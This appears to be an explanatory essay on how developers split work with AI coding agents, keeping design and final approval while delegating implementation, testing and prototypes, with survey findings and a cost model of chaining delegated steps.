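# Dividing work between people and AI agents: keeping the design and delegating the routine parts

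## What it means to keep the design and delegate the rest

People who use AI agents on a project often keep the design and delegate most of the building, testing and documentation. The design is the choice of what the result should do and how its parts fit together. Programmers have taken this division furthest. Software engineers were already arguing over who should design and who should build in the 1970s, when humans did both jobs.

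Suppose a veterinary clinic wants to replace its paper diary with an online booking system. Somebody has to decide who may read an animal's medical record, whether an emergency can displace a routine appointment, and whether client data is stored on the clinic's own machine or with an outside company. These decisions depend on what the clinic wants. The project also needs a login page, a calendar, reminder emails, a few hundred automated tests and a guide for the receptionists. Thousands of existing projects include similar parts, and a developer can check fairly quickly whether a new one works. So the developer might make the decisions with the clinic and delegate the rest to an agent.

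An agent is an AI model with tools that carries out a multi-step task, such as editing files and running tests, with little human input. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) defines a coding agent as a large language model combined with a general-purpose harness, the instructions, tools, tests and automatic rules the model works within. Claude Code and OpenAI Codex are examples. People keep the core of a project, the part that is new, hard to reverse or dependent on what they want, such as the clinic's open questions. They hand agents the periphery, the part that follows known patterns and that people can check, such as the login page. The person in the architect role sets the goals, structure and constraints, divides the work and decides what to accept, and may well write code too.

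For the reminder emails, the developer writes a specification, a statement of what the work must do and what limits it must stay within: one email the day before the appointment, none if the owner has cancelled, and never a diagnosis in the text. The agent writes the code and some tests, which are small programs that run part of the software and compare the result with the expected one. One test would cancel an appointment and confirm that no email goes out. The agent records its work in commits, each of which is a reversible change to the code, as Demirer, Musolff and Yang explain in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026). Then it opens a pull request, a set of changes proposed for review before they join the project. In code review, somebody reads the changes, asks for corrections, and either merges the changes or rejects them.

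Most of the human effort therefore comes at the beginning and the end. Elevate's *The future of agentic coding* (2026), an article in a newsletter for programmers, describes a feature that requires changes to the server, the user interface and the tests. Three agents work on it at the same time and each returns a pull request. The developer then reviews the pull requests and makes them fit together.

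### Novelty, design and reversibility

"Keep the design" combines three questions. Is the work novel, or does a known pattern cover it? Is it design (deciding what should happen) or execution (making it happen)? If it goes wrong, how bad is the damage, and can anyone undo it? In the clinic, design work is often also novel, and mistakes in it are often harmful and hard to undo, which is probably why people treat the three as one question. For example, the rule on medical records is a design choice, it has to suit this particular clinic, and nobody can take back a leaked record.

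A database migration, which moves stored data from one structure to another, can be routine without being reversible. Suppose the clinic's old client list keeps name and telephone number in a single field and the new one needs two. Programmers have written scripts for this many times, and writing one involves no decisions about what the clinic's system is for. But if the script drops the last digits of some numbers and then deletes the original field, the clinic loses those clients' numbers, and reverting the commit restores the old code but not the data. A developer who delegates whatever is routine would hand over the migration, while one who delegates whatever is reversible would keep at least the decision to run it. With a tested backup, the second developer could delegate that decision too, because people can partly arrange reversibility in advance, which they can't do with novelty.

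| Task at the clinic | Known pattern? | Design or execution? | Can someone undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding who may read medical records | Only in part | Design | No, once a record leaks |
| Migrating the client list | Yes | Execution | Only with a backup |
| Trying an unusual layout for the booking page | No | Design | Yes, in minutes |
| Computing a timetable from surgery lengths, shifts and free cages | No | Execution | Yes, until staff rely on it |

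Any one of these reasons is enough to put work in the core, so the core includes more than design. It includes the migration and may include the timetable, where the clinic has said exactly what it wants and the hard part is finding a method. The booking page is outside the core, even though it is new design work, because a developer loses very little by letting an agent try five versions.

### Brooks on who should design

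Fred Brooks managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers and then of their operating system, OS/360. The operating system project went badly in places, and Brooks (1975) tried to explain why in *The Mythical Man-Month*. Large systems need many workers, who have to coordinate with each other. Two people form only one pair, but four form six, so the time spent talking soon offsets the work the extra people contribute.

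Harlan Mills proposed one remedy, which Brooks called the surgical team. Ten people work on a program, but a single "surgeon" specifies, designs, codes, tests and documents it. The others support the surgeon. A tester devises test cases, a toolsmith builds special tools, an editor reworks the documentation, and a clerk keeps the records. A "copilot" discusses the design and knows all the code but is responsible for none of it. The team resembles a developer working with a set of agents, except that the surgeon writes the code, which today's developers tend to delegate.

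A closer precedent is Brooks's proposal to separate architecture from implementation in systems too large for one team. By architecture he meant the complete specification of what the user sees. A clock's architecture is its face, hands and winding knob, and its implementation is the mechanism inside the case. Brooks wanted few architects because he considered conceptual integrity the most important quality of a design. He thought a system should reflect one set of ideas, even if that meant leaving out good features that didn't fit, and that only one person or a few like-minded people could achieve this.

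Brooks's main evidence is a mistake of his own. The architecture manager for OS/360 had 10 people and wanted ten months to write the specifications, three more than the schedule allowed. Another manager had 150 programmers who would otherwise sit idle, and offered to do it on time. Brooks gave them the job. They finished three months late, the quality was much lower, and he estimated that the lack of conceptual integrity added a year to debugging. This is one project, described by the man who made the decision. Still, the account reflects badly on him, and he reports that the separation had worked well on IBM's Stretch computer and on the System/360 hardware.

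If implementation becomes much easier, the surgical-team argument implies that teams should shrink, because software can do much of the helpers' work and one person with agents has fewer colleagues to keep informed. But easier implementation doesn't make a muddled design coherent, and it lets people build a great deal on that design before they notice the problem. The reason for starting implementation early is also weaker than it was in the 1960s. Brooks rushed the specification because 150 people were waiting for work, whereas an idle agent costs almost nothing.

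Brooks also wrote that designing an implementation takes as much invention as the architect's work of designing what the user sees, and that the ratio of cost to performance depends mostly on the implementer. If he was right, people who delegate all execution also delegate some of the inventive work, as in the small example of the clinic's timetable.

### Essential and accidental difficulty

*No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1987; first published in 1986) divides the difficulties of software work into essential ones, which lie in the nature of the software, and accidental ones, which come with the current way of producing it. The essential work is specifying, designing and testing a structure of interlocking concepts, while the accidental work is expressing that structure in a programming language and checking that the code represents it faithfully. Brooks thought earlier advances, such as high-level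 languages, had removed only accidental difficulties, and that too few of these remained for any single invention to bring a tenfold gain in productivity within ten years.

The work that remains limits how much faster a project can go. If a tool eliminates work that takes a share *a* of the total time, and the rest takes as long as before, the project runs 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks's rule of thumb for schedules gave a third of the time to planning, a sixth to coding, a quarter to testing components and a quarter to testing the whole system. On that schedule, a project would run only 1.2 times as fast if coding took no time, and three times as fast if testing took no time either. A tenfold gain would require eliminating nine-tenths of the work.

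Two recent works apply the distinction to generative AI. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026) classes boilerplate, translation between languages, documentation and some debugging as accidental, and understanding users, negotiating trade-offs and designing abstractions as essential. *The Specification Paradox* (2026) adds that developers spend some of the saved effort understanding, checking and integrating generated code, and that plausible code can lead them to trust a model too much. Both are sensible readings of Brooks, but the distinction would become circular if "accidental" came to mean whatever a machine has learned to do. Brooks avoided this by naming the essential tasks in advance, so people can check how well agents do them.

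Parts of his argument are out of date. He expected little from artificial intelligence, but he was thinking of the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s. He also doubted "automatic programming" because he thought people usually have to specify how to solve a problem and can't just state it. Developers now do state the problem. Demirer and colleagues describe them assigning a feature or a bug to an agent, which plans and carries out the steps.

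Brooks's account of why specification is hard has aged better. *No Silver Bullet* argues that clients do not know what they want, and that they cannot specify a program completely and correctly until they have tried some versions of it. Even a perfect proof that a program meets its specification does not show that the specification is right. Brooks therefore recommended building quick prototypes and growing a system bit by bit from something that already runs. This complicates the formula above, which assumes that faster implementation leaves the rest of the work constant. If an agent can build a working prototype in an afternoon, the clinic finds out sooner that its receptionists hate the calendar, so the essential work may speed up too.

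### From autocomplete to agents that work alone

GitHub Copilot, launched in June 2022, suggested the next lines of code while a developer typed. From early 2025, tools such as Claude Code could take a description of a task, edit several files and run the tests while the developer watched and approved. On 19 May 2025, GitHub introduced an agent that developers could assign a task to as they would a colleague. It works on a remote machine and returns a draft pull request. Ververs and colleagues date the next jump to November 2025, when they say Claude Opus 4.5 made agents reliable enough for mainstream use. In the 2025 workflows they studied, however, people still decided the architecture.

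METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks capability with a "50% time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time (Fithian, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon at about five hours for Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which followed two and a half months later, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks of about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information on METR's latest update. Models' judgment lags behind their ability to complete such tasks. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's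 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

Agents do less well in daily work than on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes agents that carry out well-defined research tasks of up to a few days under human direction, but people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) covers a second OpenAI report, from November, in which agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. They succeeded at 79% of training-run checks but failed 75% of the time on complex code for running finished models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal figures with extrapolations from METR's benchmark. The extrapolated length of task that agents complete 80% of the time is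 33 times what OpenAI observes in its own work and 41 times what Google observes in its own. A developer deciding what to delegate next week should probably give more weight to the internal figures, since they come from real requests in messy projects. These figures also suggest that the kind of task matters at least as much as its length.

### Why the evidence comes from software

Demirer and colleagues give two reasons for studying software. Several generations of AI tools have already spread through the profession, so researchers can compare them. The work also passes through definite stages, from lines of code to commits, pull requests and releases, and platforms such as GitHub keep a dated record of each, which few other occupations have. The agents are also unusually good at this work. Models had a lot of existing code to learn from, and developers can train them by reinforcement learning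 wherever a computer can check the answer, as it often can in programming and mathematics.

The same features make delegation look better in software than it might in other fields, and Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not carry over. At the clinic, for example, if an agent breaks the booking page, a test may catch it within a minute and the developer can go back to yesterday's version. But if an agent drafts a poor treatment plan for a dog, the vet may learn of it weeks later and has no earlier version to restore.

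## Which tasks developers keep and which they hand over

Ververs and colleagues analysed what four well-known programmers wrote in 2025 about dividing work with agents. They then based a questionnaire on the results to see whether a wider group of developers divided the work the same way in 2026.

The four were Mitchell Hashimoto, creator of the terminal program Ghostty; Armin Ronacher, creator of the web framework Flask; Peter Steinberger, founder of a PDF software company; and Simon Willison, co-creator of the web framework Django. The researchers wanted people who had built real software with agents, had a reputation before agents existed, wrote about failures as well as successes, and said they had no ties to the companies selling the tools.

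### What four programmers kept in 2025

Hashimoto published every agent session behind one feature, a less intrusive update notice for Ghostty on the Mac. He started with a rough plan, asked the agent for a detailed one before it wrote any code, and then delegated the work in small pieces. When the agent produced a critical bug and kept failing to fix it, Hashimoto researched the problem, couldn't solve it either, and changed the design so that the notice would appear in the bottom-right corner in the window styles that caused trouble. Later he restructured by hand the code that connects the interface to the logic behind it, because he expected a clean structure there to help the agent. He let the agent update everything that depended on that code, and reviewed the result himself before merging it. So he was still designing during implementation, partly in response to the agent's mistakes.

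Ronacher designed the database and overall structure of a production system himself, using AI as a sounding board. He delegated the cloud setup, which he disliked doing, to AI, and it took days instead of weeks. He also described a rate limiter, a component that caps how often a client may send requests, that an agent wrote. The code ran, but it stored its data badly and lacked jitter, the small random delays that stop many clients from retrying at the same moment. Ronacher considered these flaws easy to fix for someone who knows rate limiters but dangerous for anyone else.

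Willison gave agents minor chores, such as clearing up warnings about outdated functions, but he also had one get an AI model running on a machine he didn't know well. The agent took 40 minutes and needed three more prompts, and he had breakfast while it worked. This was a good job to delegate because he could check the result by seeing whether the model ran. Steinberger delegated the most, working with three to eight agents at once. By December 2025 he read little of their code, though he still chose the programming language, the outside components and the structure of the system.

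Ververs and colleagues conclude that all four developers kept the purpose of the software, its architecture, the standard it had to meet and the responsibility for it. Agents wrote most of the code, ran tests, traced how existing code worked and built prototypes. The four disagreed about how much of the code to read. Ronacher reviewed every line, while Steinberger watched the agents work and looked at key parts. So two people can keep the design and still know very different amounts about what they have built. All four were experts who were succeeding with agents, so we can't tell from their accounts how the same division works for a beginner.

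### What developers said in 2026

The survey ran from 4 August to 15 September 2026. After removing people who skipped many of the main questions, gave the same answer to every task or failed an attention check, the researchers had 242 usable responses. Of these, 171 came from people who used coding agents at least monthly and 69 from people who did not; the other two people had skipped a question needed to classify them. Each respondent saw 19 tasks and chose who should do each one, on a five-point scale from "the human alone" to "the agent alone". The table groups the two human answers together and the two agent answers together.

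| Task | Users: human | Users: both equally | Users: agent | Non-users: agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final judgment that a change is ready to ship | 86% | 8% | 6% | 3% |
| Deciding what a task must achieve | 83% | 9% | 8% | 5% |
| Deciding when and why to do a large cleanup | 74% | 17% | 9% | 1% |
| Defining what counts as evidence that a change works | 73% | 16% | 11% | 6% |
| Developing and critiquing ideas in a specification or plan | 54% | 31% | 15% | 6% |
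| Judging which information matters for a task | 46% | 26% | 28% | 7% |
| Reviewing a change for gaps and risks | 36% | 28% | 36% | 18% |
| Splitting work into pieces a human can review | 27% | 30% | 43% | 14% |
| Implementing and checking with tests | 15% | 19% | 66% | 21% |
| Carrying out mechanical cleanup and fixes | 8% | 14% | 78% | 40% |
| Building throwaway prototypes | 4% | 12% | 84% | 38% |

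Agent users mostly kept decisions and delegated execution. For example, 74% wanted a human to decide when a large cleanup is needed, and 78% wanted an agent to do the mechanical part. The questionnaire's wording may have increased this contrast, because the researchers separated deciding from doing in many items and told respondents to rate only the part named.

The survey's 19 tasks don't include choosing an architecture, so it doesn't directly test whether people keep the design. The closest task is probably developing and critiquing the ideas in a specification or plan, which 54% of users gave mainly to a human, compared with 86% for the decision to ship. If that task represents design work fairly, developers already share a good deal of design thinking with agents and are more reluctant to share approval of the result.

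Ververs and colleagues also used the four programmers' writings to predict the answers to 15 of the items. They averaged the answers on a scale from 1 (human alone) to 5 (agent alone) and counted a task as shared if the 95% confidence interval lay entirely between 2.5 and 3.5. Eleven predictions held, two were unclear and two failed. Both failed predictions concerned tasks that the 2025 programmers had treated as human work and the 2026 users treated as shared. One task was judging which information matters for a task (average 2.75), and the researchers attribute the change to agents getting better at finding and managing relevant information. The other was splitting work into reviewable pieces (average 3.21), where they attribute the change to better planning by agents.

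These explanations are plausible, but the survey did not test them. The comparison is also between four experts' blog posts and 171 other people, so it can't show that anyone changed their mind. An average in the middle of the scale can also hide disagreement. Only 26% of users thought the human and agent should judge relevance about equally, while nearly half gave the task to the human and more than a quarter gave it to the agent.

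Non-users ranked the tasks in much the same order but would keep far more of them. Only 21% would give implementation and testing mainly to an agent, compared with 66% of users, and there was no task that a majority of non-users would delegate. The gap is much smaller for the decision to ship, which hardly anyone in either group would delegate. Most non-users did use some AI tools for development, since only 18 of the 242 respondents used none; many presumably used chatbots or autocomplete. Experience with agents may make people more willing to delegate, and 68% of users said they let AI do more as they gained experience. But people who already trusted AI may also have been the first to adopt agents, and a survey taken at one time can't separate the two explanations.

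Among users, 90% thought that developers should be as accountable for an agent's defective code as if they had written it themselves, as did 94% of non-users. The researchers asked this after the questions about tasks, so that thinking about blame wouldn't push people towards assigning tasks to humans. Accountability may well explain why so many people keep the final decision, but because almost all of them accept it, it can't explain much of why some developers delegate much more than others.

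The sample limits how far the percentages generalize. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and LinkedIn groups, so the respondents were self-selected, and 63% of those who named a country worked in Germany. German and other respondents gave similar answers, with averages at most about a third of a point apart, which suggests that nationality didn't distort the results much. People with strong opinions on agents may still have been more likely to respond. The researchers also asked who *should* do each task, and developers in a hurry may delegate more than they think they should.

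### Design and planning at Microsoft

In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) did ask about system design. They asked 448 Microsoft developers to describe in their own words where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. Three language models then sorted the 1,535 answers into five levels of autonomy, and two researchers checked a sample. At level 2, AI makes suggestions and the developer does the work. At level 3, AI does the work but the developer must approve it. From level 4 up, AI also makes the decisions, and the developer can at most step in to stop it.

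The typical answer was level 3 for development and level 2 for design and planning. The odds of accepting a higher level were 58% lower for design and planning than for development. For testing, code review and security, the odds were 67% higher than for development, perhaps because checking is already part of that work. One participant wanted AI to support design but not lead it, since a design mistake could derail a whole project. These results are better evidence that developers want to keep the design than the German-led survey is, although they come from a single company and cover what developers want in the future.

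A third survey found a smaller difference between kinds of work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 agent users how independently their agents worked in each of 11 activities. Developers most often granted high autonomy, letting the agent work largely by itself, in testing (53%) and documentation (51%), and least often in planning (34%).

### Delegation inside Anthropic

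*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) is an earlier study of staff at the company that makes Claude. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 transcripts of their work with Claude Code from that February and August. The participants were heavy users with a stake in the product, their answers were not anonymous, and the models they used are now well over a year old.

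The interviewees tended to delegate work that was easy to check, well defined, separate from the rest of the project, or boring. They also delegated code whose quality didn't matter much, such as a script for a single experiment. Some handed over simple jobs in areas they didn't know; one engineer, for example, used Claude for Linux problems. The interviewees kept strategy and those design decisions that required taste or knowledge of the organisation. Many expected this boundary to move as models improved.

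Developers also kept tasks that were quicker to do than to explain. One engineer called this the "cold start problem". Claude lacked the engineer's extensive knowledge of how the team's code worked, and writing it all down would have taken longer than doing the job. A developer with ten minutes of work might not use an agent at all.

Staff used Claude in 59% of their work on average, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it. Some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean handing over work that needs no checking, and others work that needs only a quick look. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire behind the study, offered 0–20% as the lowest answer to its question about the following year, so the band probably also includes people who could fully delegate nothing. The low figure fits the interviews, in which engineers described working back and forth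 with Claude and checking its output.

The transcripts show that the boundary between the tasks developers keep and those they hand over moved between February and August 2025. The share of Claude Code use that involved design or planning rose from 1.0% to 9.9%, and the share that involved new features rose from 14.3% to 36.9%. These are shares of a changing total, so they don't measure how much more design work Claude did. A conversation about design also doesn't mean that Claude made the decision. Hashimoto's request for a plan would count as planning, for example, even though he reviewed the plan and later abandoned part of the design.

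Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer than earlier figures to showing who decides. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by users in general, from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the planning decisions, about what to do, and Claude made most of the execution decisions, about how to do it. According to the newsletter Sensemaker, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions. If so, Claude also made about 30% of the planning decisions. As Brooks argued, some decisions about how to build something are design decisions too, and a count that treats every "how" decision as execution could miss them.

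The amount of code an agent writes is a poor measure of how much its user has delegated. According to The State of AI, an online publication, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. Claude can write all of the code even when an engineer chooses the architecture, corrects its work ten times and approves every change.

In April 2026, Anthropic also launched a survey of Claude users in many occupations, and linked about 9,700 of the responses to records of how those people used Claude. The survey asked what share of their work AI could do entirely by itself. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports that 33% chose 30–60% of their tasks, 14% chose 60–90% and about 4% chose nearly all. The title overstates the result, because its "half" of users includes everyone who answered 30% or more. Asked what AI would never be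 able to do, people most often mentioned work that needs judgment and an understanding of the situation, much as Anthropic's engineers had.

### Which criterion predicts delegation best

The distinction between deciding and doing fits the table well, but it doesn't explain which execution tasks developers keep. Most of what they could delegate on a given day is execution, and they still do some of it themselves. Their choice might depend on each of five things: how new the task is, how easy the result is to check, how much is at stake, what context the agent lacks, and whether they enjoy the work.

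Novelty is a poor predictor of which tasks developers keep. Agent users were most willing to delegate building throwaway prototypes to try out alternative approaches, which is often the most exploratory work in a project. Anthropic's staff did keep conceptually difficult problems, but a problem can be difficult without being new. None of these researchers asked people to rate how novel each task was, so the evidence is indirect.

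Ease of checking has the most support. Anthropic's interviewees named it, and so did many of the 154 people who told Ververs and colleagues in their own words how they would like to work with an agent. Their conditions for leaving an agent to work alone included a clear task (23 mentions), a result that is easy to check (17), a result that a person can review (11) and low stakes (10). These counts are rough because an AI agent did much of the sorting. The survey may also have influenced the answers, since respondents had just read about a familiar change where it was "clear what is wanted and easy to see when it is right". For that change, 34% of agent users preferred to collaborate with the agent throughout instead of handing the job over and judging the result. For a change in unfamiliar code or with subtle requirements, where mistakes would not be obvious, 78% did. The two cases differ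 in clarity and familiarity as well as in ease of checking, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of these. Clarity and ease of checking are also hard to separate because nobody can check a result without knowing what it should be.

Developers seem to delegate less at once when the stakes are higher. On important business software, those interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) usually gave agents only small tasks that took about a minute or less. One of them let an agent run for 20 to 25 minutes on a prototype. There is also less need to check for mistakes that would do little harm, which may be why prototypes are so popular to delegate even though it is hard to say whether one is "correct". The Microsoft data provide weaker evidence that stakes matter. A task's importance to developers had no detectable effect on the autonomy they would accept,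 but feeling accountable for it made them somewhat less willing to let AI produce the work. Both are only approximate measures of what could go wrong.

People keep short jobs in code they know well, and decisions that depend on what an organisation wants, because agents lack the context for them. If agents are getting better at finding the relevant files and documents themselves, as the shift in the 2026 survey suggests, the cold start problem should shrink. But an agent can't look up a decision that nobody has made yet, such as whether an emergency at the veterinary clinic should displace a routine appointment.

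Enjoyment has a small effect on which tasks developers keep. Anthropic's staff said that 44% of the work they did with Claude was tasks they wouldn't have enjoyed. At Microsoft, developers were less willing to let AI make decisions in tasks they identified with and enjoyed. A rise of one standard deviation on the measure of identification and enjoyment lowered the odds that they were willing by 22%. In the Ververs survey, only 14 of the 154 written answers gave a purely personal reason, such as the satisfaction of making something, though people may prefer to give reasons that sound professional.

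Judging from what people say, ease of checking is therefore the best guide of the five criteria to what developers delegate, with low stakes as a partial substitute. Nobody in these studies rated the same tasks on all five criteria and then recorded which ones developers actually handed over.

Who the developer is may predict what they hand over better than the general kind of task does. Wu and colleagues attributed 27.6% of the variation in autonomy to consistent differences between developers and only 2.1% to differences between activities. Most of the rest could reflect the combination of person and activity, or measurement error. A broad label like "testing" covers both easy and hard things to check, so the 2.1% doesn't mean the task is irrelevant. In the Microsoft study, the kind of work and the developers' measured attitudes and experience together explained about 7% of the variation,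 and adding each person's general tendency raised this to 49%.

How much people delegate also depends on the tool. Anthropic found that the median blog post written in its chat products took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median one written in Claude Code took a single prompt.

At Microsoft, experience with AI and tolerance for risk predicted how much autonomy people would accept. Years of experience in software did not, even though experienced programmers can check more of the work. Ronacher could see at once that the rate limiter lacked jitter, but some developers may hand over the same task because they are comfortable with the risk, whether or not they would notice the mistake.

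## When delegating a step saves time, and what the remaining work is worth

Delegated work still takes human time, because somebody has to explain the task and check the result. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) examines how a firm should divide a sequence of steps between people and AI to use as little human time as possible. It shows that giving AI a step that a person does better can save human time overall if the steps around it suit AI well.

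### The cost of an AI chain

In their model, a step is manual if a person does it without AI, augmented if AI does it and a person then checks it, and automated if AI does it and nobody checks it before AI starts the next step. Suppose a data scientist defines a business question, has AI find the data, build the analysis and draft a report, then checks only the report and presents it. The data search and the analysis are automated, and the drafting is augmented. Together, these three steps form an AI chain, a run of consecutive AI steps in which a person checks only the last result.

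The verification cost of a step is the human time needed to instruct an agent and check one attempt. If an attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and the person tries again after every failure, it takes 1/*q* attempts on average. A step with verification cost *t* therefore has an expected cost of *t*/*q*. In a chain, every step has to succeed in the same attempt, and the chance of that is the product of the steps' success rates. The person pays only the verification cost of the last step:

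expected cost of a chain = *t* of the last step ÷ (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ)

A longer chain is less likely to succeed, but each attempt takes no longer to check. In the model, the agent's working time is free, as it would be under a flat subscription.

Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with three steps. For the veterinary clinic's reminder emails, the developer's steps could be to trace how the old system stores appointments, decide what to send when one animal has two appointments on the same day, and write the email code. The times and success rates below come from the paper, with the times read as minutes.

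| Step | By hand | Verification cost | Success rate | Expected cost with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace the old system | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | 26.3 |
| Decide the two-appointment rule | 6 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 11.7 |
| Write the email code | 8 | 4 | 0.9 | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, the developer should do the tracing and make the decision, and the agent should write the code. That takes 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 minutes. But if the agent does all three steps in a row and the developer checks only the finished feature, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 0.26. The developer then needs an average of about 3.9 attempts at four minutes each, or 15.6 minutes.

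### A design step between two routine ones

Delegating the decision to the agent saves the most time overall, even though the developer can make it in about half the time it takes to get a good one out of the agent. The tracing that comes before it takes 25 minutes to do by hand and another 25 to check on its own. The agent nearly always gets the tracing right, so including it in a chain of delegated steps adds little time. If the developer made the decision by hand, they would have to stop the agent after the tracing and check it there, which delegating the decision avoids. If the developer did the tracing anyway, delegating the decision would be a mistake, since the agent would need 14.8 minutes of supervision for the decision and the code together, compared with 10.4 when the developer decides and the agent only writes the code.

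People trying to save time can therefore end up delegating design decisions that they are better at making. An agent asked to "add reminder emails" will settle the two-appointment question somehow, and the developer may never learn that there was a question. In the model, design is like any other step, and a wrong decision only means another attempt. That may be reasonable for a duplicate email, but a mistake in the rule on who may read medical records can do harm that another attempt won't undo.

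The same numbers also suggest how to keep the decision cheaply.

| Arrangement | Expected minutes |
|---|---|
| The developer does everything by hand | 39.0 |
| Each step goes to whoever does it more cheaply alone | 35.4 |
| The agent traces and decides, the developer checks, then the agent writes the code | 16.7 |
| The agent does everything in one chain | 15.6 |
| The developer decides first, then the agent traces and writes the code in one chain | 10.7 |

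An extra check just after the decision adds only about a minute to the full chain. Better still, if the decision doesn't depend on the results of the tracing, the developer can make it first and write it into the specification. The agent's two routine steps are then adjacent, and the total is 6 + 4/(0.95 × 0.9), or 10.7 minutes. This last row goes beyond the paper's example, which keeps the order fixed, but follows from the same formula. It is a good argument for settling the design before implementation starts, except where people can't decide until they have seen something working, which Brooks thought was the usual situation.

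### Why the order of the steps matters

In a separate example from Demirer and colleagues, the order of the steps alone determines whether AI is worth using. A project has two easy steps and two hard ones. An easy step takes 8 minutes by hand or 6 minutes to check if AI does it, and AI succeeds 70% of the time. A hard step takes 6 minutes by hand or 3.5 minutes to check, and AI succeeds 30% of the time. Delegated on its own, an easy step takes an average of 6/0.7 = 8.6 minutes, slightly more than by hand, and a hard step takes 11.7. If easy and hard steps alternate, delegating a chain of steps doesn't save time either, so a person does all four by hand in 28 minutes.

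If the easy steps come one after the other, AI can do both with a single check per attempt. Together they take 6/(0.7 × 0.7) = 12.2 minutes instead of 16, and the whole project takes about 24.2 minutes. Both versions have the same number of steps that AI can do reasonably well, so that number is a poor guide to how much time AI will save. People planning a project for agents might save time by grouping the judgment calls in a few places, with long routine stretches between them.

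The model also explains why a small improvement in AI can suddenly change who does a step. Demirer and colleagues take the steps that stand for the decision and the email code above, and let AI's success rate on each rise with its general quality, α. The rate is α for the code and α¹¹ for the decision, which is much harder for AI. At a quality of 0.90, the person makes the decision and AI writes the code. Raising quality to 0.92 saves only a tenth of a minute, because AI still writes only the code, slightly better. Just above 0.92, it becomes faster to give AI both steps in one chain, and an improvement from 0.93 to 0.95 saves more than two minutes.

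When the decision moves to AI, AI gets it right only about 42% of the time. People who want to minimise their own time would hand over the decision long before AI made it as well as they do. In the model, the step never returns to a person as AI improves further.

### Where the assumptions may fail

These savings depend heavily on the assumption that checking a chain takes no longer than checking its last step. Checking the tracing on its own takes 25 minutes, but within the chain, the developer relies on a four-minute check of the email feature to reveal any mistake in the tracing too. If the agent misread how the old system stores dates, a test reminder will probably go out on the wrong day, which would reveal the mistake. But if the agent overlooked a field that marks animals as dead, the developer may not find out until an owner complains.

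Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that checking time could grow as the chain gets longer, but argue that chaining still saves time as long as each added step adds less checking time than the step would take on its own. That is right, but the margin can be narrow. In the example, the full chain loses its advantage over the 35.4-minute arrangement once a check takes about nine minutes instead of four.

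The model also assumes that the person catches every error. Suppose the developer accepts one in ten of the faulty results. About three-quarters of the full chain's attempts are faulty, so 22% of accepted results would contain a mistake, compared with about 1% if the agent writes only the email code. Missed errors would also end the retries early, cutting the full chain's time from 15.6 minutes to 12.1, so careless checking would look like an improvement to anyone who measured only the time.

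Finally, the model treats failures as independent, both between steps and between attempts. Failures that coincide within an attempt would help. If the agent got the tracing and the code wrong only when it also got the decision wrong, the chain would succeed 30% of the time instead of 26%. Failures that persist from one attempt to the next are more worrying. If a failed attempt means the agent can't do this particular job at all, the developer should try once and then go back to the 35.4-minute arrangement. The expected total is then about 30 minutes, which saves five minutes instead of the twenty the model predicted. In practice it is hard to tell bad luck from inability, so the developer may waste several more attempts before going back. Hashimoto had this trouble with the Ghostty bug that the agent kept failing to fix.

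### Evidence from occupations and business processes

Demirer and colleagues looked for signs of chaining in two large descriptions of work. O*NET, a US government database, lists about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations, but not in the order people do them, so the researchers had the language model GPT-5-mini order each occupation's tasks. The American Productivity & Quality Center's Process Classification Framework covers 13,482 steps in 525 groups of business processes, in an order that practitioners recorded. The researchers identified the tasks that people already did with AI using a 2025 Anthropic dataset that links conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks.

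Tasks done with AI tended to be next to each other. They came in runs of 1.45 tasks on average in O*NET and 1.16 in the business processes, longer than in random orderings of the tasks. An O*NET task was about 11 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the task immediately before or after it was. The difference fell to between 4 and 6 points in comparisons within the same group of occupations or the same type of activity. In those comparisons, tasks two places away made no detectable difference.

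The researchers also tested whether people use AI less when the tasks suited to it are scattered through the work. In the business processes, when scattering was one standard deviation higher, the share of steps done with AI was 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations lower. In O*NET they found no clear effect. They suggest that because a language model guessed the order of the O*NET tasks, the order may be too inaccurate to show one. This is plausible, but it also lets them discount a result that doesn't match the first.

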